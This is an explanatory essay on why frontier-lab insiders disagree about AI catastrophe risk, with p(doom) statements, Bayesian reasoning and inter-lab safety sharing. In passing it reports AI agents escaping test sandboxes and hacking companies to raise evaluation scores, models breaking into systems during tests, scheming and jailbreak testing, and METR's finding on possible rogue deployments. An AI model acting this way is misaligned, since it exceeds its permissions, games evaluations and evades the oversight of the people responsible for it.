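# Why people at frontier AI labs disagree about catastrophic risk, and what this says about their inside knowledge

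## What is the argument, and what would count as shared private knowledge?

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Five of them are at the centre of a long dispute about risk: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which has been part of Elon Musk's SpaceX since February 2026. Many of their leaders and researchers have said publicly how likely they think AI is to cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm of similar scale. These estimates, informally called p(doom), range from negligible to one in four or more, and people usually give them without a fixed definition or a date. Here, an insider means a leader or researcher who works at one of the five labs or recently did.

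Evan Hubinger and Yann LeCun are near opposite ends of this disagreement. At Anthropic, Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs, regards any figure as a wild guess and thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). While still at Meta, he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems" in a post that The Decoder covered.

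Hubinger and LeCun each held a senior research post at a company that trains very large models. The comparison is imperfect, since neither worked with the other's models and LeCun had left Meta by the time Hubinger wrote. But other people in comparable posts do not settle the disagreement. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, reports an interview in which Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, would say only that the odds were "not zero" and called anything beyond that guessing.

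Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026). Gold (2026) complained in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from such a source take it for an expert estimate. That can easily lead them to suspect that people inside the labs have seen something that everyone else has not. The main reason to doubt this suspicion is that insiders disagree with one another.

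### What insiders can see

The labs train models on very large computing clusters, test them, and release some as products. At each stage their staff see things that outsiders learn late or never. They work with unreleased models. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The training was by then eleven days old. Staff also have the training records, which show how a model's abilities and behaviour changed during training. They run internal tests and write the incident reports when a test goes wrong.

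One such incident became public on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the days before the announcement, a researcher at OpenAI could have known about the break-in while a counterpart at Meta did not.

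Evidence about catastrophic risk is lab-specific if one lab has it and the others lack it. It is shared private knowledge if insiders at all the labs have it and outsiders lack it, even if the labs have not told one another. For example, if all five labs had watched their own models break out of tests and kept quiet, this behavior would have been shared private knowledge, even though each lab thought it was alone. Evidence that a lab has published is neither kind. Shared private knowledge could also be reassuring. If every lab had found, but not published, a method that reliably reveals what a model is trying to do, insiders would have a reason for calm that the public lacked.

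The labs certainly hold some private evidence. Lab employees wrote in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about their systems' capabilities, the adequacy of their safeguards and the risk levels of different harms. It is unclear whether any of this evidence would settle the argument about catastrophe for a reasonable person who saw it.

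### The argument in steps

The case against decisive inside knowledge has three premises and a conclusion. After each comes the question that tests it.

1. Insiders at the five labs see similar evidence about the risk. *Do the labs see the same evidence?*
2. If that evidence were decisive, it would bring their estimates close together, whatever they had believed before. *What can a spread of estimates reveal about shared evidence, and do views converge when the same evidence reaches everyone?*
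3. Their estimates are far apart. *What do people at the five labs say about the risk?*
4. So the evidence they share is not decisive, and something else accounts for the differences. *Did people hold these views before they saw the evidence, and do commercial and political interests shape what they say?*

The conclusion is only that insiders share no decisive evidence. They may still share important evidence, which could have doubled every insider's estimate of the risk without bringing those estimates closer together. The argument also doesn't favour low estimates, because it counts against shared proof of safety as much as against shared proof of danger.

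The estimates may also be less far apart than they seem, because they are for different events. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", with no date. In a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised, 272 researchers put a 12% chance on dangerous AI capabilities causing a catastrophe (more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2030. One person could hold all three views without contradiction. Two people disagree only if they give different probabilities for roughly the same event, as Hubinger and LeCun appear to do.

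### What "decisive" means

A car with noisy brakes illustrates the terms. The driver thinks there is a 10% probability that the brake pads are worn out. This is the driver's prior, the probability a person gives a claim before considering a given piece of evidence. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

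Then the brakes squeal. Suppose that worn pads squeal on 60% of trips and good pads on 10%. The squeal is six times more probable if the pads are worn than if they are not, and that six is the likelihood ratio. To take the evidence into account, the driver multiplies the odds by it:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1 to 9) × 6 = 6 to 9

Odds of 6 to 9 are a probability of 6 in 15, or 40%.

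A passenger who trusts the garage started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The same squeal moves the passenger to 6 to 99, a little under 6%. Both people heard the same noise and did the sum correctly, but they still disagree. Now a mechanic takes off the wheel and shows them the pads. What they see is, say, 1,000 times more probable if the pads are worn than if they aren't. The driver is now more than 99% sure the pads are worn, and the passenger more than 98%. The squeal was also evidence, but only the sight of the pads had a likelihood ratio large enough to outweigh the difference between their priors. A ratio very close to zero would also bring them to agree, with both nearly sure that the pads weren't worn.

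Odds also measure the spread between insiders' estimates better than percentages do. Going from 10% to 25% triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3, while going from 10% to one in a thousand divides them by 111. If their numbers referred to the same event, Hubinger and Amodei would be fairly close, and one moderately strong piece of evidence could move either of them to the other's estimate. An insider for whom "negligible" means one in a thousand is very far from both.

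### Knowing the models and knowing the future

Most of what people at the labs can see is what models do now. P(doom) also depends on how fast the next models improve, whether methods for controlling today's models still work on much stronger ones, how governments and companies respond, and whether a loss of control would lead to mass death. Inside evidence is strong for current models and gets weaker for the later steps.

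In a hypothetical example, two researchers have read all of their lab's logs and agree that there is a 50% chance of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within ten years. One thinks there is a 40% chance that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe if built, and the other thinks the chance is 1%. Their overall estimates of the risk are therefore 20% and 0.5%. The estimates differ only because the researchers disagree about what superintelligence would do, which neither has observed.

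The public dispute seems to be more about future AI than current systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, as Axios noted. Coxon does not contest this. He told CNN that he is scared by the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent, not by its current abilities, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects a permanent loss of control if someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment.

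Even the records leave room for interpretation. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests, and described them as operational failures more than alignment failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it emphasized alignment instead. It said that mistakes in the test setups had made the break-ins possible, but that the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to break in. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* presents this alongside the view of Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents of a kind that better security practice might address. Anthropic had the best possible access to its own records, yet its interpretation of them changed within weeks.

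Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the labs, distinguishes the two sorts of knowledge most sharply. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but saw little reason to credit lab staff with broad expertise about how the world works outside their technical field. He argued that even if a superintelligence had a motive to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to the death of every human. Lab staff can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that they are the first to see how fast models improve, which is among the best available clues to what comes next. Gold's observation that no field has a track record of predicting AI-caused extinction also counts against a confident estimate of 0.1% as much as against a confident 10%.

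### What else could explain the differences

If shared evidence does not determine insiders' risk estimates, three other things might. The simplest is their priors. An insider who accepts this explanation would say that they had a view about whether minds smarter than ours would be controllable long before they saw a training run, and that what they have seen since has shifted their estimate from that starting point.

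Selection is the process by which people with certain views come to join, stay at or leave a lab. It could explain the disagreement even if nobody changed their mind. People who fear the technology would apply to the lab that talks about that fear, people who find the fear silly would work elsewhere, and some of the worried would resign. Nolan reported that Coxon, who worked at both companies, said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" while Anthropic's understand the risks well. Either selection or a difference in what the two labs have seen would produce that contrast, so it doesn't help distinguish the two explanations.

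Incentives can bias people who sincerely believe what they say. Someone whose salary, shares and friendships depend on building AI may be a little too easily persuaded by reassuring arguments, and someone whose company presents itself as the careful one may be similarly swayed by alarming ones.

All three explanations accept the argument's conclusion. Its rivals each reject a premise.

A rival explanation is that insiders share an alarm despite their different numbers. On this view, percentages express worry poorly, and what insiders ask for shows more agreement than their figures do. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote, in a post that Zeteo collected, that he did not know his probabilities for literal extinction but found the current pace "frankly terrifying". In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter called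 *Pacing the Frontier*. Its central request, quoted in Willison (2026), was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter is better evidence of common concern than any set of percentages, though Fortune (2026) found its wording careful and slightly vague, which makes it easier for people with different fears to sign. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that more senior employees are more concerned. If senior people see more, this hints at strong private evidence, but it could equally mean that the most worried people joined first and rose. LeCun's views are also hard to reconcile with a shared alarm.

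Others would say that insiders at different labs see different evidence, and that their estimates differ because their labs' models and incidents do. Someone who had read OpenAI's full record of the Hugging Face break-in might reasonably worry more than someone whose lab had seen nothing like it. If this is right, one lab could have nearly decisive evidence even though estimates vary widely, and the way to find out is to pool what the labs know. People who have worked at two labs can help compare them. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's worry a common sentiment among her peers. This is some evidence against a sharp difference between those two labs, though it comes from only one person's circle.

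The last rival explanation is that the public statements are insincere. If so, the published figures don't show how much people's beliefs differ, and they reveal little about the evidence behind those beliefs. People who hold this view disagree about whether the statements understate or exaggerate the speakers' real fears. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press and express fear in private. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes critics who hold the opposite view, arguing that alarm excites investors and brings on regulation so costly that new competitors cannot enter. Musk, responding to the reaction to Coxon's post, called it a "psy op (for lack of a better term)" with groundwork laid long before. But he has also put his own p(doom) at around 20%, so he cannot think that every high estimate from a lab owner is insincere.

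## What do people at the five labs say about the risk?

The argument's third premise is that insiders' estimates are far apart. Lists of p(doom) figures show a wide spread, but most leave out what each person meant and by when. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that the estimates it charts differ in their conditions, time horizons and definitions of "doom", and should be compared with caution. The original statements are mostly short, and many of the important ones come from a single week in September 2026.

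### The September 2026 exchange

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He had been at Anthropic for only about four months, according to The Next Web.

He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting other people's beliefs, and he gave a date but no probability. A researcher who puts the chance at 1% and another who puts it at 50% could both agree that AI "could" kill everyone. The date is also ambiguous. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) takes it to mean 2030, while others might take it to mean the end of 2029.

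Most of the thread was about how the labs behave. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, not fake. Coxon said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. In his sixth post, he suggested "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

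Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Zeteo's collection of posts. Speaking only for himself, he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, which runs to September 2036. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Other researchers voiced support for Coxon. paddo noted that Samuel Marks and Joe Benton of Anthropic called his account "broadly accurate". Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of getting through this alive, and that the fear was real, not a marketing trick. Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team said in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. paddo argues that replies like these, more than the message itself, explain why the thread reached 169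 million views, while Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 reached 6 million. The replies are good evidence that this fear is common among safety researchers, but much weaker evidence about lab staff in general, since people unconcerned by the thread had little reason to post.

Sam Altman gave his answer on Friday, September 11, in an interview with Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune. By then, Coxon's date and Hubinger's number had been conflated. In a newsletter about the interview, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's exclusive interview with Fortune's Alyson Shontell*, Shontell (2026) referred to an Anthropic researcher's prediction of a greater than 10% chance that AI kills all of humanity by 2030, which neither Coxon nor Hubinger had said. Other reporters understated the warnings. In *'Gambling with our lives'*, Huamani (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that "some"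 people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade, which is much milder than what Coxon wrote.

Altman was responding to the combined version when he told Shontell (2026), in *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*, that a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade is unacceptable and that no one should take that kind of risk. He insisted that OpenAI had not taken it and would not. The Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reports that, when asked whether there was a 10% chance of extinction, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. In a third account of the same interview, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Oreskovic (2026) writes that Altman rejected a 10% risk of "a catastrophic AI outcome", which could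 fall well short of extinction.

Calling a 10% risk unacceptable is a judgment about how much risk people should tolerate, not an estimate of how much there is. But Altman also insists that OpenAI has never taken such a risk, so he must think its work so far has carried less than a 10% chance of killing everyone. That fits poorly with his not knowing how anyone could estimate the chance, though a person can be confident that a risk is below some level without being able to put a figure on it. He was less reassuring about future work, telling Shontell that he did not think the company could "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on alignment and on understanding what a model is doing.

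### The record at each lab

Dario Amodei's 25% comes from an Axios event in Washington in September 2025. Jim VandeHei, Axios' chief executive, asked Amodei for his p(doom), which Axios' *Amodei on AI* explained as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and answered more broadly, giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a mediocre future or a disaster from which the world recovers. He seems to have been dividing the future roughly into good and bad, so the 25% is best read as a rough estimate.

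In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Logan Bartlett, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. He counted misuse by people and states as well as failures of the AI itself. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Axios and Shontell, 2026) still gave that range as his estimate in September 2026.

Amodei's statements have become more urgent since the Axios event. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that doom is inevitable but wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", a line SiliconANGLE (2026) highlighted. In an essay on September 12 he warned that swarms of rogue agents might seize control of the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid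 safety concerns*. The next day he said "We need to slow down" in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, and told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Coxon had given no probability for Amodei to agree with, and Amodei's 25% estimate, which journalists still quote, was by then a year old. So paddo goes too far in concluding from the CNN remark that the two had never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in control.

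OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that AI systems would probably drive more and more of their own development over the next few years, and he called for "extreme caution". paddo lists him among those who confirmed Coxon's account, but his statement would also be consistent with putting the chance of extinction at 1%. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, was more specific. He saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

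People at Google DeepMind have mostly avoided figures. Demis Hassabis, its cofounder and chairman, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no p(doom) number because a number would imply precision that isn't there, but that the risk was above zero and probably not negligible. Lila Ibrahim's "not zero" is similar. Shane Legg, another cofounder, gave a very wide range in 2011. In May 2023 he and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (quoted in *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). Altman and Amodei also signed it, but Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun did not. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left the lab in June 2026, backed Coxon. He wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could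 kill everyone, and that working out how to stop it had been "literally my day job".

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said on Fridman's podcast in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". These statements can both be true if by "underlying" he meant the risk before people do anything about it.

There is less on record from Meta than from the other four labs. In a July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be rigorous about them, but he did not discuss extinction. Neither he nor Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab, appears in the p(doom) lists that Axios and Fortune published in September 2026. Meta's place at the sceptical end of the range is therefore based mostly on the views of LeCun,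 who has left the company.

The figure that most lists give for xAI is Elon Musk's, which he borrowed from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023. At a conference in March 2024, Musk said there was some chance that AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with Hinton that it was about 10% or 20%. Hinton calls the figure a gut feeling, and has since told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, Musk said that AI would most likely be good, and that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it.

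| Person | Estimate and date | Outcome meant | Horizon or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% (September 2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Could", no figure (September 2026) | Rogue agents take over the internet | As little as six months | CBS News |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% (September 2026) | All humans die | Ten years | Zeteo |
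| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No figure; 10% would be unacceptable (September 2026) | All humans die | End of the decade | Shontell, Deccan Chronicle |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | No figure; "extreme caution" (September 2026) | Not stated | Next few years | The Next Web |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | "Meaningful risk" (September 2026) | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | Chivers |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Above zero, no figure (July 2025) | "Doom", undefined | None given | Lex Fridman's podcast |
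| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | No figure; signed joint statement (May 2023) | Extinction | None given | Center for AI Safety |
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | "Not zero" (2026) | AI wipes out humanity | None given | Royle |
| Alex Turner, left Google DeepMind in June 2026 | "Could", no figure (September 2026) | Everyone dies | None given | Zeteo |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No figure; "novel safety concerns" (July 2025) | Not stated | If superintelligence arrives | His letter |
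| Shengjia Zhao, Meta | Absent from the September 2026 lists | – | – | Axios, Shontell |
| Yann LeCun, left Meta | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (2026) | "Doom", undefined | None given | Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 10% or 20% (March 2024) | AI ends humanity | None given | Conference remarks |

### Extinction, loss of control and "going badly"

Extinction, loss of control of AI, and things going very badly are three different events. Extinction would count as things going very badly, so nobody can consistently think it more likely than a very bad outcome. Loss of control is related to both, but it can happen without extinction, and extinction can happen without it. Humans could survive under an AI they don't control, and a terrorist could use an AI that does exactly what its user asks to design a virus that kills everyone.

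In a September 14 post, Altman named two ways that AI could go "very badly": humans could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power and impose its worldview on everyone else (summarised in Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). The second outcome might involve no deaths. Three weeks later he said the world should accept some "bad things" happening with AI, according to a headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page. Both "bad" and "loss of control" clearly cover a wide range of outcomes. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh) reports that Altman thinks AI could escape human control, but that he resisted calling the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents a total loss-of-control event.

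Christiano's estimates vary widely depending on the event. In May 2023, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reported his estimate for an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. That spring Christiano had also published a fuller set of numbers, because people kept quoting him for different things. He gave 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, from any cause. He gave 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future in that period, so a journalist could have accurately reported his p(doom) as either 20% or 46%.

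The same reasoning can reconcile Amodei with Hubinger. Suppose that a person gives a 25% chance to any very bad outcome, and thinks that two in five of those outcomes would be extinction. Then:

chance of extinction = 25% × 2/5 = 10%

However, Amodei gave no date, while Hubinger's figure is for the next ten years. If only four in five of the very bad outcomes came within ten years, half of those would have to be extinction to reach 10% (25% × 4/5 × 1/2 = 10%). The two statements are therefore compatible, but Amodei and Hubinger may still disagree. Amodei has not said what share he would give to extinction, and Hubinger's "greater than" 10% could mean 11% or 40%.

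### Dates and conditions

The newsletter that changed Hubinger's deadline from 2036 to 2030 kept his number the same, which made the claim much stronger, because an event is less likely to happen in a shorter time. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years, a little over 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger probably doesn't think the risk is even. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 would put most of the danger early, while someone who expects it in 2035 would put almost none of it before 2030. Two people with very different figures for 2030 might therefore agree about how dangerous superintelligence is and disagree only about when it will arrive.

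Hinton has given different figures at different times. He has said that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, and Bensinger and colleagues record him saying in April 2024 that he thought the existential threat was "more than 50%". He explained at the time that the higher figure was his own view, and that he usually gave a lower one to allow for the opinions of people who worry less. An honest estimate can include or leave out colleagues' opinions, but lists of p(doom) values rarely show which it does.

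Some of the most alarming statements are conditional. Christiano's prediction of a permanent loss of control applies only if someone builds superintelligence without better alignment, and he added that most people could die if that happened, according to Axios. To use hypothetical numbers, if he put the chance of losing control under that condition at 80%, and the chance that someone builds superintelligence that way at 25%, his overall estimate would be 20%. A colleague who agreed on the 80% but trusted governments to step in might lower the 25% to 5%, which would give an overall estimate of 4%, and their disagreement would be about politics.

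### People who give no number

Altman, Pachocki and Hassabis have given no percentage, but that doesn't mean they think the risk is low. In a September post, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI gave no odds for extinction but said that humanity would be "quite lucky" to find and stay on the narrow path between all the bad outcomes at the current pace. He presumably thinks success is less likely than not. He may well be more pessimistic than Amodei about the overall chance of things going badly, yet a list of p(doom) values would have no number for him.

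There are good reasons to refuse to give a number. Altman and Hassabis object to the method, and people with high and low estimates share that objection. Hinton and LeCun disagree sharply about the danger, but both call such numbers wild guesses. Axios observed that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If so, Hubinger and Altman might both think that nobody knows and that it could be terrible, and differ only in whether they are willing to express that as a number.

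That reading has limits. Hubinger said "greater than 10%" and gave the absence of a plan as a reason for worry. Altman said that no one should run a 10% risk and that OpenAI hadn't. If Altman privately believed Hubinger's figure was right for the whole industry, he would have to explain why OpenAI's share of that risk was so small. He has not been asked this in public, or at least has not answered.

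### Which differences remain

The figures Amodei, Hubinger and Musk gave range from 10% to 25%, but they are rough and refer to different events or periods, so the three could hold almost the same view. Their statements don't show that they do, but the gap between their figures isn't evidence that they disagree.

LeCun's disagreement with them is real. He and Hubinger were both talking about doom, and no plausible definition of it reconciles their estimates. Suppose LeCun puts the chance of a nuclear holocaust in the next ten years at 5%, which would be gloomy. His "a lot less likely" might then mean 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Hubinger's minimum is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Those odds are eleven times higher, and a lower, more typical estimate of the nuclear risk would widen the gap.

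Altman and Coxon also disagree about whether OpenAI is gambling with people's lives. Coxon says it is, and Altman says it has taken no gamble of that size. Both have seen OpenAI from the inside, Altman as chief executive and Coxon as a member of the pretraining team, so this is the closest example in the record of two people judging the same company at the same time. They may still have different thresholds for what counts as a gamble.

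The third premise therefore holds, but it rests on evidence from fewer people than the lists suggest. Every percentage in the table from someone who still works at a lab is 10% or higher. The only clear statement that the risk is very small comes from LeCun, who no longer works at one. Many people at Meta, Google DeepMind or xAI may think the danger is negligible and see no reason to say so, but there is little direct public evidence of this. To find out, someone would have to ask staff at all five labs for the probability of the same event by the same date.

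## Do the labs see the same evidence?

The argument's first premise is that insiders at the five labs see similar evidence about the risk. Nobody can compare the labs' private records, but we can read what they publish, and a good deal is known about what they tell one another and which outsiders they give access to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a lot of evidence in common. Meta seems to have less in common with them, and xAI exchanges little with the others.

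### Publishing, and testing each other's models

When a lab releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's safety tests and their results. For the card on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had eleven experts in biology and chemistry test whether the model could help someone make known weapons. They found it strong at drawing together published work and weak at anything that needed a new approach. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies twice a year, collects many such results, and staff at any rival lab can read them.

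Labs also sometimes publish broader assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, one of the two internal reviewers, knew the case for that fairly reassuring conclusion well, and less than a year later he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. The two judgments are compatible because the report covered models in use in the summer of 2025, while his estimate also covers models not yet built. A researcher at OpenAI who read the report would have had much of the same evidence about Claude and could still have reached a very different estimate for the decade.

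In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released. Each lab relaxed some external safeguards on its models so that the other could run its tests. Both published their results in August.

OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models were best at following an operator's standing instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They refused to answer up to 70% of hard factual questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. In tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aim, Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall, and Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

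Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. None seemed seriously misaligned, and o3 was the most robust, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The other three were more likely to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

Little of this surprised OpenAI. The company said that it had already found similar strengths in its reasoning models, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its own research priorities. It found some of the scenarios most novel, such as tests of whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". So two teams with separate tools saw much the same things in the same models. But OpenAI had some reason to say that it already knew about its models' faults. The exercise also covered only released models, so neither lab learned what the other was seeing in its next one.

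### Private channels

The labs also share some unpublished information. In March 2025, the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, agreed to exchange information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls the scope of the agreement "deliberately narrow".

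In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had shared information of this kind, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. These mostly help a company stop people from misusing its models. None of the examples is about models acting autonomously, the part of the agreement closest to loss of control. The agreement also doesn't seem to cover forecasts of how quickly the next models will improve, on which p(doom) partly depends.

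Meta belongs to the Forum and xAI doesn't. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026, the Forum's executive director listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The Forum has said it wants to try sharing information with other frontier companies.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since begun working together on safety. OpenAI revealed in September 2026 that they had been doing so for several weeks, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that they were planning a standards body based on a proposal by Demis Hassabis and modelled on the self-regulator of US stockbrokers. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight,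 according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Some outside testers also see evidence from several labs. METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, ran a pilot study in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Each also shared non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI, and about the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four. The public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents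 could make one that was hard to shut down.

METR's study is the closest anyone outside the labs has come to checking what several of them privately know. Its conclusion was worrying, but a sceptic and a pessimist could both accept it and still disagree about extinction. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not made it remove anything important to its conclusions. But it acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell from its report whether one lab's evidence was much more alarming than another's.

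Staff who change jobs take with them knowledge that isn't written down, such as which experiments failed and how worried their former colleagues were. Jacob Coxon went from OpenAI to Anthropic, as Jan Leike had in 2024. Anna Wang went from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, and Shengjia Zhao from OpenAI to Meta. Confidentiality agreements limit what they can pass on, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Coxon, for example, had already left OpenAI when its agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026.

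### Where xAI and Meta stand

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026, using evidence collected up to June 3. It counted each company's publications on technical safety relevant to extreme risks, and a panel of seven experts graded how well each company tests its models for danger. The table shows some of these results, along with whether each company belongs to the Forum and took part in METR's study.

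| Lab | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 | Of these, in 2026 | Grade for risk assessment | Forum member | Gave METR internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 8 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 7 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 28 | 5 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 9 | 3 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
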